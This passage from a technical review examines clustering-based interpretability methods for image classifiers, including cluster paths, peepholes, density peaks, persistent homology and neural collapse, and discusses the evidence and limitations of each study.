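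According to the paper, cluster paths offer "layer-wise statistical correlation as opposed to causal, neuron-specific guarantees". A random forest can predict an answer from codes that the network never uses, so only an intervention could show whether the codes affect the network's output.

### Noise, rotation and small shifts

With random noise of standard deviation up to 0.10, agreement stayed at 97% or more and accuracy at 99% or more. At 0.25, agreement was 90% and accuracy 93%. At 0.50 and above, agreement fell to less than 40% and accuracy to 73%. "Accuracy" here probably means the share of the network's answers that stayed the same, since it is 100% for unaltered pictures even though the network misclassifies about one test photograph in eight.

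Small geometric changes had a clearer effect on the paths. The table gives the averages for 1,000 photographs:

| Change | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of 10 degrees | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Change in size of up to 10% | 90.8% | 95.5% |
| Shift of up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| All three together | 77.4% | 90.4% |

A 5% shift moves a 64-by-64-pixel image by only about three pixels, yet it accounts for most of the loss. A likely explanation is that Kroeger and Bindschaedler flattened the convolutional output, which makes the codes sensitive to position. Channel averages would probably have given more stable codes.

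They propose agreement as an early warning, because codes begin to change while most answers stay the same. The two percentages are hard to compare, though, since one averages over four codes and the other concerns a single answer. Codes can also change without any important change in the network, because a slight change is enough to move an image across the border between two clusters if it was already close.

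In the earlier results on adversarial examples, the order was reversed, and Lee and Vijayan's symbols still indicated the original class after an attack had changed the answer. Both results are plausible, because random noise moves activations in every direction and will push some across cluster borders by accident, whereas an attack is designed to find the shortest way across the border between two answers. A stable path therefore doesn't guarantee a stable answer, or vice versa.

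### Reading the images on a path

A path is useful to an auditor when its images have something visible in common. Two paths for grey hair differed only in the first code. One contained mostly men in formal suits, and the other contained men and women in pictures with yellow and pink tints. Two paths for blond hair also differed only in the first code. One contained women with darker blond hair against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, and several brown-haired people whom the network had misclassified as blond. The other contained platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds, and its displayed pictures included no errors.

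Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest that warm backgrounds probably led the network to classify brown hair as blond. They found some support in CRAFT, another method for extracting visual concepts from a network, which ranked warm, yellow and pink hues among the most important concepts for the blond class. However, saliency maps for two misclassified photographs highlighted eyes, noses and mouths rather than the background, though two photographs are too few to settle the matter. A simple test would be to replace the warm background of a misclassified picture with a neutral one.

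Some paths revealed problems with the labels instead. Among the men with short dark hair on one brown-hair path, five were labeled "black", though they looked like the others. The network may have made no serious mistake, since people who label photographs also have to draw a line between dark brown and black.

In a larger test, Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied the method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They used 20 clusters in each of three hidden layers and 100 in the output layer, which allows 800,000 paths. Their 150,000 images followed 28,712 of these paths, or 3.6%. That percentage overstates the concentration, because 150,000 images could have followed at most 19% of the possible paths. If the clusters in different layers were unrelated and equally common, the images would follow about 137,000 different paths. The actual number is much lower, so clusters in different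 layers tend to occur in particular combinations, or some clusters are far more common than others.

The 1,000 most common paths contained 47% of the images. The remaining 53% were spread over nearly 28,000 paths, averaging about three images each, so an auditor who studied only the common paths would miss more than half the dataset. The paper reports neither purity nor faithfulness for the transformer, and purity would be hard to interpret when so many paths contain only a few images.

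To label the codes, Kroeger and Bindschaedler showed a language model, GPT-4o-mini, groups of images whose paths differed in only one layer, and asked for the visual feature that distinguished each group. The labels for the first hidden layer included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones", and those for a later layer separated clear skies from cloudy backgrounds. Other labels were vague, such as "forms", "shapes" and "light". The paper gives examples of labels but does not test how well they predict which new images a code will include. Chiaburu and colleagues used such a test for the directions found by sparse autoencoders, and it would also work for codes.

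### Rare paths as a warning of unfamiliar images

If familiar images follow common paths, a rare path may indicate an image unlike the training data. Kroeger and Bindschaedler built a detector on this idea. Unlike the earlier experiments, they coded each layer's activations as six numbers: the maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and length. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud with its own width and orientation.

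An image that fits its cluster poorly receives the code −1 in that layer. The detector looks up how often the complete path occurred in training and flags the image if the path was too rare. The table gives the average AUROC over seven kinds of unfamiliar image, including other photograph collections and pure noise:

| Familiar images | Network's highest probability | DkNN | ODIN | Rare paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
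| CelebA faces | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

ODIN separates familiar from unfamiliar images by adjusting the network's probabilities and slightly changing the input. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the positive cases, cluster paths wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of the others, compared with 21% to 84% for the alternatives.

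The gain on CIFAR-10 is large, but part of it may come from tuning. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using 10,000 pictures from a collection of random images that was also one of the seven test sources. The other six sources were separate, so tuning cannot explain the whole result. It is also unclear how much the paths add to the six statistics and the test of fit in each layer. A useful comparison would be to count the layers with a code of −1 and ignore the rest of the path.

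### Peepholes and the directions in a layer's weights

K-means treats all differences between activation vectors alike, including those that the next layer ignores. The peephole method first removes some of these ignored differences. Manovi (2026) explains the method in detail in a doctoral thesis from Bologna, *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*.

A dense layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector of constants $b$. Manovi joins the two into one matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the input directions that the layer amplifies most:

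$$[W\,|\,b]=P\,\Sigma\,Q^\top,\qquad v=Q_\kappa^\top\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

The columns of $Q$ are these directions, in order of amplification, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the amount for each. Keeping the first $\kappa$ columns gives a short vector $v$, which the thesis calls a corevector.

A layer might multiply one input channel by 3 and another by 0.01, and pass the results to separate outputs. If the first channel varies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 50, k-means on the raw inputs would group images mainly by the second channel, although it changes the layer's output by at most 0.5, compared with 6 for the first. A corevector with $\kappa=1$ keeps only the first channel, so the clusters follow the channel with the larger effect on the layer's output.

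The choice of directions depends only on the weights, so the corevector would leave out the second channel even if that channel varied between 0 and 5,000 and could change the output by 50. A layer may also strongly amplify a direction that later layers don't use. Manovi acknowledges that the strongest directions may not be the most relevant to the network's overall function, and treats them as a convenient way to examine its structure.

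The next step is to cluster the corevectors, after giving every coordinate the same spread. A count table then supplies the share $\Pi_{cj}$ of each class $j$ among the training images in cluster $c$. With $m_c$ for the degree to which a new image belongs to cluster $c$, its peephole is

$$p_j=\sum_c m_c\,\Pi_{cj}$$

Suppose an image belongs 70% to a cluster in which 80% of images are cats, and 30% to one in which 17% are. Its score for "cat" is $0.7\times0.80+0.3\times0.17\approx0.61$. The score uses ordinary proportions, so it avoids the distortion caused by applying softmax to raw counts in the symbols study. With suitable annotations, the labels in the count table could be "fur", "wheel" or any other property people can recognise, instead of classes.

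### Agreement between one layer and the answer

Manovi first examined the dense layer before the output of VGG8b, a small relative of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. When she replaced the layer with a version that kept only nine of 1,024 directions, accuracy fell by less than 0.1%, so the network hardly needs the discarded directions in that layer. This is stronger evidence than a match with labels because it comes from changing the network and observing its answers. It supports the corevectors but not the clusters, since the altered layer still receives the exact position of an image along all nine directions.

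The number nine probably comes from the number of classes. Both datasets have ten classes, and ten class centres, measured from their common mean, span at most nine dimensions. Little other information is useful for classification in a layer so close to the output.

Manovi used ten clusters, one for each class, and compared the class of each image's nearest cluster with the network's answer. For most images the two agreed and the answer was right. Disagreements were concentrated among similar classes, such as cats and dogs or shirts and tops. She stresses that agreement is a sign of consistency, not of correctness, because a network and its clusters can share the same error. The agreement is unsurprising so close to the output, particularly as she used class labels to choose the number of directions.

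Manovi also blended pictures of two classes in varying proportions. The network's probabilities changed abruptly from one class to the other, while scores based on distance to the cluster centres changed gradually and began to fall earlier. She interprets this to mean that the hidden layer contains information about ambiguity that is not visible in the output. The difference may be partly due to the two scales, since dividing all of a network's class scores by ten before converting them to probabilities would also smooth its curve, without changing its hidden layers.

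### Following class scores through many layers

For larger networks, Manovi placed peepholes at many depths and combined them into a map with a row for each class and a column for each layer. When a vision transformer processed a photograph of a sunflower, the map showed evidence shifting steadily towards "sunflower" in later layers, with a weaker trace in the "bee" row. The average map for sunflowers had the same trace. Manovi attributes it to photographs that contain both, though bees and sunflowers may also share clusters because of their colours.

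She turned the maps into a confidence score. For every class, she averaged the maps of training images that the network had classified correctly and confidently, which gave a prototype $\bar P$. The score of a new image is the cosine similarity between its own map $P(x)$ and the prototype of the class that the network predicts:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{j,l}P_{jl}(x)\,\bar P_{jl}}{\lVert P(x)\rVert\,\lVert\bar P\rVert}$$

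It is close to 1 when the layers support the classes in the usual way for that answer. The experiments used CIFAR-100 and compared the score with several alternatives. The table gives the AUROC for the peephole score and two of these alternatives. "Probability" is the network's highest class probability. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far activations lie from the average of each class, and this version of it is supervised:

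| What the score should detect | VGG-16: peepholes | VGG-16: probability | VGG-16: Mahalanobis | Transformer: peepholes | Transformer: probability | Transformer: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0.83 | 0.87 | – | 0.87 | 0.90 | – |
| Mildly corrupted images | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Severely corrupted images | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
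| Scenes (Places365) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The first row adds a comparison that the June version of the symbols study lacked. The network's own probability is a better warning of ordinary mistakes than the peepholes are, and it requires no extra work.

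Peepholes did best on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, but corruption does not always cause an error. In one of Manovi's examples, corruption lowered the score from about 0.85 to 0.75 while the network gave the same answer as it did for the clean image. An auditor checking for changes to a camera would want this warning, but one looking only for mistakes might count it as a false alarm.

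The peephole score's advantage over the network's probability is greatest for attacks by projected gradient descent. On VGG-16, the probability's AUROC was 0.44 because the network was, more often than not, more confident in its wrong answers on attacked images than in its answers on clean ones. The peephole score compares the layers with the prototype of the wrong answer, so it falls if earlier layers still support the original class. Lee and Vijayan's symbol-based score for the predicted class relies on the same kind of mismatch.

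No method was best on every test. The Mahalanobis detector was much better at recognising scenes but much worse at detecting the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that alters the classifier's answer. As in the symbols study, the attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector. The calculation took about 2.6 milliseconds per image for VGG-16, compared with 270 for Feature Squeezing, a defence that repeatedly processes the image.

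### Reaction wheels on a satellite

In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, the same group (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) applied peepholes to a network with no classes. They studied measurements from four reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that a satellite uses to turn itself, on a European Space Agency Earth observation mission. Each input is a grid of 16 successive readings from 16 sensor channels, which a convolutional autoencoder encodes as 256 numbers and then reconstructs. The researchers trained the autoencoder on normal data only, so a large reconstruction error suggests a fault.

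The tests used five kinds of artificial fault: noise, a constant offset, a single spike, a step halfway through the readings, and a rotation that changes the signal's frequencies. The autoencoder separated faulty from normal data almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 in every case except an offset on a single wheel, where it was 0.97. These figures measure only fault detection by the autoencoder, whereas peepholes are meant to show an operator what kind of fault has occurred and in which wheel.

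Capelli and colleagues reduced the layer that produces the compressed vector to corevectors of 50 numbers and grouped them into 50 clusters. They counted how often each cluster occurred with each kind of fault and, in a second table, with each of the four wheels. They report that the resulting scores helped identify and locate faults and revealed biases in what the network monitors. They rejected training a second network to classify the faults because it would be another opaque component and would need computing power on board.

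The application shows an advantage of adding labels after clustering. The autoencoder was trained without fault labels, and relating the same clusters to a different set of labels takes only a new count table. But a peephole's scores always add up to 1 over the labels in its table. If a sixth kind of fault occurred, the scores would therefore be divided among the five known kinds, and an operator might see a high score for the wrong one.

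### Paths and peepholes compared

Cluster paths and peepholes lose different information. Suppose one cluster contains mostly close-ups of cats' faces and another mostly cats running across grass. In each, 80% of the images are cats, and the rest are the same mixture of other animals. A path records a different number for each cluster, but their peepholes are identical because a peephole keeps only the class proportions. However, peepholes use the same scale at every layer, so an auditor can see at which depth the evidence for "cat" appears. A path cannot show this because its cluster numbers are arbitrary.

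The number of possible cluster paths also grows much faster than the size of a peephole map. With 20 clusters in each of ten layers, there are more than ten trillion possible paths, so most images would probably have a unique path. A peephole map for 100 classes and ten layers has 1,000 entries, regardless of the number of clusters.

Paths are better than peepholes for finding an unknown fault. In the network that had learned patch colours, a peephole with the labels "cat" and "dog" would have given a blue-patched picture a high score for "dog" in every layer, so the network would have seemed to work correctly. To expose the shortcut, the peephole would have needed a count table with a label for the patch, and an auditor would have had to suspect the shortcut already to include that label. An auditor who looked through the images on a path would have seen the blue squares.

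## Whether activations form separate groups, layer by layer

K-means, self-organizing maps and X-means can all divide one continuous cloud into clusters, so their results cannot show that a layer's activations form separate groups. Some methods can return a single group, and others measure how far apart the classes are without clustering. Researchers have applied both kinds of method at many depths of a network.

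### How to find a density peak

A group can be defined as a region where activation vectors are crowded, with emptier space around it. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked for such regions in ResNet152, a network with 152 layers trained on ImageNet. They used 300 training images from each of 300 classes, or 90,000 in all, and worked with the layers' full activations. The procedure has five steps:

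1. Estimate the density around every vector from the distance $r$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. In $d$ dimensions, the density is proportional to $k/r^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data.
2. Mark a vector as a peak if it has a higher density than all its $k$ neighbours and is not itself a neighbour of any denser vector.
3. Give every other vector the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
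4. Find the saddle between each pair of touching peaks, which is the densest point on their border.
5. Merge two peaks if the difference in density between peak and saddle could be due to chance.

The rule for merging peak $\alpha$ with peak $\beta$ is

$$\ln\rho_\alpha-\ln\rho_{\alpha\beta}<2Z\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k+1)}}$$

where $\rho_\alpha$ is the density at the peak, $\rho_{\alpha\beta}$ the density at the saddle, and $Z$ sets how strict the test is. With $k=30$ and $Z=1$, a peak survives only if it is about 2.1 times as dense as the saddle. A bell curve has one peak under this method, however many pieces k-means would cut it into. Two surviving peaks need not have a gap between them, though. Many images can lie on the saddle.

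### Peaks in an ImageNet network

The number of peaks fell in the early layers and rose again near the output:

| Layer of ResNet152 | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | Two large peaks, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 | Two large peaks, one mostly animals and one mostly artefacts |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of the images |
| 145 | Related classes together, such as spiders, dogs or four-wheeled vehicles |
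| 148 | Many more, for single classes or groups of similar ones |
| 152 | About one per class |

Doimo and colleagues compared the peaks with the labels using the adjusted Rand index. For the division into animals and artefacts, the index rose to 0.22 by layer 142. If the two peaks were the same size and the two kinds of image were equally common, an index of 0.22 would mean that about 73% of images were in the peak where their own kind was the majority, so the match was better than chance but far from perfect. For the 300 classes, the index stayed near 0 until layer 142 and then rose to 0.55.

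The index for animals and artefacts fell back to 0 as the class peaks formed, because it is based on pairs of images and most pairs of animals now lay in different peaks. Even 300 perfect class peaks would score only about 0.007 against a division into two equal halves. The network had not lost the distinction, since in the last layer the animal peaks still lay mainly on one side of the map and the artefact peaks on the other. When the researchers joined the animal peaks in order of the density at their saddles, the resulting tree separated mammals from other animals and placed similar dog breeds close together.

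Layer 142 can contain class information despite an index near 0, because two peaks cannot match 300 classes. Nearest neighbours are a better guide to that information. At layer 142, about 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, compared with 0.3% by chance, and the share rose to 72% over the remaining layers. A look-up prediction could therefore do much better than chance at layer 142 even if the codes mark no separate groups.

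The single peak at layer 34 is weaker evidence than the peaks near the output. The intrinsic dimension is highest there, and in many dimensions a small error in distance causes a large error in density. In 100 dimensions, overestimating a distance by 1% lowers the density estimate by a factor of 2.7. The neighbourhoods were also very uneven. One image was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images, and most of the images that recurred like this were simple patterns on plain backgrounds. Real but slight groups could therefore go unnoticed.

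In each of six ResNet and VGG networks, the share of neighbours from the same class rose steeply in the late layers. The rise was more gradual in a ResNet152 trained on CIFAR-10, so Doimo and colleagues link the steepness to the difficulty of the task. How abrupt the change appears also depends on the measure. A similarity score that compared the overall layout of two layers changed steadily from the early layers onwards, while scores restricted to close neighbours changed abruptly. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a longer text, presents the same peaks and stresses that the analysis uses no low-dimensional map, unlike the symbols study, which used UMAP.

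### Letting a model infer the number of clusters

A Gaussian mixture model describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, and a Dirichlet process lets the data influence how many clouds it uses. Before the shape of the data comes into play, each new vector joins an existing cluster with a probability that grows with the cluster's size, or starts a new one:

$$P(\text{cluster } j)=\frac{n_j}{n+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new cluster})=\frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}$$

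Here $n$ is the number of vectors so far, $n_j$ the number in cluster $j$, and $\alpha$ a constant the researcher chooses. The model balances this preference for few clusters against how well the clouds fit the data.

Malmgren-Hansen, Nielsen and Engholm (2017), in *Analyzing Learned Convnet Features with Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture Models*, applied the method to VGG-16, with a limit of 50 clusters. The network had been trained on ImageNet, but they ran it on 165 microscope images of gland tissue, labelled benign or malignant. In the convolutional layers, they clustered local activation vectors from single images. Deeper layers produced fewer clusters, which covered larger areas, and in layer 10 the non-background clusters seemed to mark the positions of cells.

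Layer 14 is fully connected and has no spatial locations, so each image contributed one vector to the clustering. With $\alpha=0.1$, the formula alone would give an average of between one and two clusters for 165 images, but the clustering produced seven. One of the two main clusters was 74.4% benign and the other was 92.9% malignant. Three clusters contained a single image each. The other two contained two and four images, and all the images in each cluster came from the same patient. VGG-16 had never been trained to distinguish benign from malignant tissue, so training on these labels cannot explain the match.

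The result changed with $\alpha$. At 0.2, one main cluster contained 27 images, all benign, while the malignant share of the other fell to 64%. The model may need several bell-shaped clouds to cover one group of another shape, so the number of clusters may be larger than the number of separate groups. 165 images are also very few for a layer with thousands of activations.

### Joining vectors at growing distances

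Persistent homology does not require choosing a single distance scale. *HOLE*, a tool by Athreya and Rosen (2025), starts with every activation vector as its own group, then connects all pairs closer than a distance $\varepsilon$ and gradually increases $\varepsilon$ until everything is joined. It treats groups that stay separate over a wide range of distances as real structure and groups that merge almost at once as noise.

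For points at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, two groups form at $\varepsilon=1$ and merge at $\varepsilon=7$. The long interval between these distances indicates a gap between the groups. A thousand evenly spaced points all join at the same small distance, so the method finds no separate groups. Athreya and Rosen note that this part of persistent homology gives essentially the same tree as single-linkage clustering, which always merges the two groups with the closest pair of members. One stray image between two groups can therefore make them merge at a smaller distance.

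Their main test used a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with 96.0% accuracy, and 200 test images, 20 from each class. They measured distance by the angle between vectors. To decide at which $\varepsilon$ to compare the groups with the labels, they used ordinary purity $P$ and a second score:

$$H=\frac1N\sum_c\max_j a_{cj}$$

Here $a_{cj}$ is again the number of images of class $c$ in group $j$. They call this score homogeneity, but it has nothing to do with uncertainty about the class. It is the share of images that lie in the largest piece of their own class, so it is closer in meaning to completeness. The tool selects the distance at which $0.7P+0.3H$ is highest. The table gives averages over three samples of images, with the layers numbered from 0 to 11:

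| Transformer layer | Groups | Purity | HOLE's homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 194–199 | 1.00 | 0.05–0.07 |
| 7 | 180 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 181 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Purity is high in the early layers because almost every image is a group of its own. Two hundred single-image groups have a purity of 1, but their homogeneity is only 0.05 because the largest group for each class contains just one of its 20 images. Under the uncertainty-based definition, their homogeneity would be 1.

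The selection rule favours such fragments. Joining two single images of different classes lowers the combined score by $0.7/200$, or 0.0035, while joining the first two images of the same class raises it by only $0.3/200$, or 0.0015. Leaving all the images separate therefore scores higher unless early merges within classes outnumber those between classes by more than two to one. Separate images score 0.715, and layer 9 reached only about 0.74. The low values in early layers therefore show that near neighbours often belong to different classes. They do not rule out groups based on something else, such as colour, because the rule would have rejected a division into colours.

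The result at layer 11 is much stronger evidence of separation. On average, about 17 of a class's 20 images were in one group, with few images from other classes. One close pair of images joins two groups, so large pure groups can stay separate only if there is a gap all around them. Athreya and Rosen repeated the analysis with ten samples of images and each time found nine or ten groups at layer 11 after removing very small ones. In a second set of measurements, which tested the effect of storing the network's weights less precisely, the unaltered network had a homogeneity of 0.85.

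The unfiltered number of groups is less informative because it depends on the sample size. At layer 11 it was 23 with 250 images, 138 with 500 and 464 with 2,000, so it cannot be used to estimate how many patterns the layer contains.

Noise in the images broke up the groups. With the strongest Gaussian noise, accuracy fell to 68.3%, the number of groups rose from 33 to 128, and homogeneity fell from 0.87 to 0.37, but purity stayed at 0.95. Athreya and Rosen conclude that noise makes classes split into smaller groups instead of mixing. But with 200 images in 128 groups, the average group has fewer than two images, and purity is bound to be high for groups that small.

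### HOLE on a convolutional network

In a narrower convolutional test, Athreya and Rosen applied HOLE only to the output of the last block of a ResNet-50 with 89.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The classes were moderately separated and merged at shorter distances than in the transformer. The evidence consists of diagrams, without purity or homogeneity scores.

Gaussian noise reduced this network's accuracy to 63.0%, and parts of the class groups remained visible. When the researchers set a random 10% of pixels to black or white, accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing, and the groups almost disappeared. Storing the weights with less precision altered the groups without changing the accuracy. None of these tests covers an early or middle convolutional layer.

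### Class separation in VGG-16

Potgieter and colleagues measured convolutional layers one by one with the Davies–Bouldin index, treating the classes as clusters. They trained their VGG-16 on CIFAR10 and a small network with four convolutional layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained each network from four random starts with batch normalisation and four without. They averaged each channel over all locations, divided each resulting vector by its length, and used 15,000 training images.

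In both networks, the index fell with depth, so the classes became better separated. In VGG-16 they were almost completely separate by the thirteenth and last convolutional layer. Batch normalisation gave better separation except in layers 11 and 12. The study reports VGG-16 results only from layer 6 onwards, because earlier results varied too much between random starts to be informative.

The networks had almost memorised these training images. VGG-16 classified about 99.98% of them correctly, but its accuracy on test images was only 86.0% with batch normalisation and 79.4% without it. Separation in the last layers would probably be worse on new images.

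Potgieter and colleagues also ran k-means without labels for every $k$ from 2 to 15 and kept the $k$ with the lowest index. The selected $k$ started small and reached ten, the number of classes, only in the final layers. In VGG-16 without batch normalisation, it fell in the middle layers before rising again. The overall increase from a few clusters to ten resembles the sequence in ResNet152, where two broad peaks came before the class peaks.

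However, the Davies–Bouldin index needs at least two clusters, so this search could never conclude that a layer has no groups. A low value does not establish gaps either. If k-means cuts an evenly filled line of length 1 into $k$ equal pieces, the average distance to each centre is $1/(4k)$ and neighbouring centres are $1/k$ apart:

$$\frac{1/(4k)+1/(4k)}{1/k}=0.5$$

The index is 0.5 for every $k$, even though the line contains no groups. It is useful for comparing the same ten classes across layers, but not for deciding whether k-means has found real groups.

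### Neural collapse in the last hidden layer

Separation near the output has a well-documented cause. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks had learned to classify practically every training image correctly. Over this last phase, the activations that feed the final classifier approached a simple arrangement:

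- The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so all its images approach the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal and maximal angles between them. For $C$ classes, the cosine of each angle approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Three classes, for example, end up 120 degrees apart.
- The weights of the final classifier line up with the class means.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

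The classes keep moving apart even after the network stops making mistakes, because training reduces a loss rather than the number of errors. The usual loss for one image is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so the weights keep changing.

After a complete collapse, k-means with one cluster per class has an almost perfect solution, with the class means as its centres, so purity and homogeneity on the training images are close to 1. K-means also uses the nearest-mean rule to assign a new vector to a cluster. Successful training should therefore produce a match between late codes and classes, and this match reveals little about which features of the pictures the network relied on. Collapse is another reason to expect the high look-up accuracy in the last block of Lee and Vijayan's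 networks, though those networks may have been less collapsed than these.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the activations of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed less on test images than on training images. In several other settings, more collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on new ones. Tight clusters on training images therefore don't guarantee that a network has learned features that generalize to new images.

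### How far collapse extends into earlier layers

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured the same properties at every depth of VGG11, ResNet18 and a network without convolutions. They trained the networks on five small image datasets and compared each one with itself before training, a baseline that the studies of functional codes and symbols lacked.

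Variation within classes fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept growing through the last layer. The nearest-mean rule already matched the network's predictions in shallow layers on digits and house numbers, but only in the last layers on CIFAR-100. Unlike on the other datasets, variation within classes did not clearly fall during training on CIFAR-100. All these measurements come from training images.

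An early fall in variation seems to contradict the late appearance of class peaks in ResNet152. Part of the explanation is the data, since Doimo and colleagues also found a more gradual change on CIFAR-10. The measure matters as well. Parker and colleagues used

$$\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_B^{+}\,\Sigma_W\big)/C$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the variation between class means, and $^+$ marks a pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse ignores every direction in which the class means do not differ. Suppose cats lie at $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$, and dogs at $(-1,5)$ and $(-1,-5)$. The class means differ only along the first axis, where neither class varies, so the measure is zero. The nearest-mean rule also classifies every animal correctly. Yet k-means with two clusters would split the animals along the second axis and put as many cats as dogs in each cluster.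 A layer can score well on both of these measures while its most visible groups have nothing to do with class.

Other studies also found that collapse is a matter of degree. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the deepest activations usually vary less within classes than those of intermediate layers, but they do not collapse exactly. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that as the share of wrong training labels grew, a network tended to need more layers before the nearest-mean rule could reproduce the labels. Late layers can apparently group images by memorised labels, whereas in earlier layers, whether the groups match the labels seems to depend more on whether the labels go with visible features.

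Theoretical work has begun to cover the layers in between. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that, in a simplified setting, the number of layers divided by their width controls how quickly variation within classes falls from one layer to the next. The networks have no step that replaces negative sums with zero. Their inputs are all equally similar, whatever their class, so any separation in the hidden layers must come from training. Photographs of the same class, by contrast, often resemble each other before the network processes them.

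This resemblance can make clusters in an early layer match the classes even without training. The loss also depends on an early layer only through the layers that follow it, so an early layer can mix all the classes without raising the loss, provided later layers can still separate them. For these two reasons, neural collapse doesn't settle whether clusters in early layers match the classes.

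## Clusters that do not follow the class labels

Networks with random weights show how closely codes can match classes without training. Compact clusters may follow a picture's colour, texture or layout rather than its subject. Codes that do follow the subject may divide it more finely or more coarsely than the dataset's labels do.

### What a network with random weights already separates

A convolutional network carries class information before any training. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment with an AlexNet whose weights were random. A small classifier trained on the activations of its last convolutional layer reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A random filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, so similar patches produce similar outputs, and images of the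 same class often contain similar patches.

The same paper lists the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each convolutional layer of AlexNet. DeepCluster, in the middle row, is the paper's own method, which trains the network without labels:

| How AlexNet got its weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
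| DeepCluster, without labels | 12.9% | 29.2% | 38.2% | 39.8% | 36.1% |
| Training on ImageNet labels | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

A linear classifier trained on layer 1 activations is 60% as accurate when the network's weights are random as when they have been trained on labels, but in layer 5 it is only 28% as accurate. A match between codes and classes in an early layer is therefore much weaker evidence of learning than an equally good match in a late layer. Codes from a random network would probably carry less class information than these accuracies suggest, because k-means groups images by their largest differences, whereas a linear classifier learns from labels and can use faint differences among thousands of activations.

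Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which visual properties an untrained network preserves. They generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained linear classifiers to identify each property from the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50. Each property had seven values, so guessing would be 14.3% accurate. Colour was the easiest to identify, followed by shape, then texture. The classifiers identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50.

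A second dataset contained large letters built from small copies of another letter. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the large letter and the small one with more than 60% accuracy each, where chance was 4.3%. In ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%.

Training made the property that the network had to classify easier to decode from its activations and the other properties harder, though they could still be decoded above chance. Hermann and Lampinen then made two properties predict the label equally well. When these were colour and shape, colour could be decoded almost perfectly after training, while shape was harder to decode from some AlexNet layers than before training. Shape had the same advantage over texture. Networks thus tended to learn whichever property was easier to decode before training.

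Colour is therefore the first alternative explanation to rule out when codes form clusters, even if the network was trained on class labels. In an extreme case, a network learned the colour of a planted patch instead of learning to tell cats from dogs.

### An untrained control for a count table

Comparing a count table with one from an untrained network is cheap, because it needs no training and reuses the same images. A researcher would run it as follows:

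1. Give several copies of the architecture new random weights. If it contains batch normalisation, recompute each channel's mean and spread on the images, because the stored values belong to the trained weights.
2. Record the activations of the same layer for the same images, with the same pooling and scaling.
3. Run k-means from scratch on each copy, with the same $k$. The trained network's centres are useless here, since channel 17 of a random network has no connection with channel 17 of the trained one.
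4. Fill a count table from one set of images and measure look-up accuracy on another.
5. Repeat step 4 with the labels of whole images shuffled, which gives the chance level.

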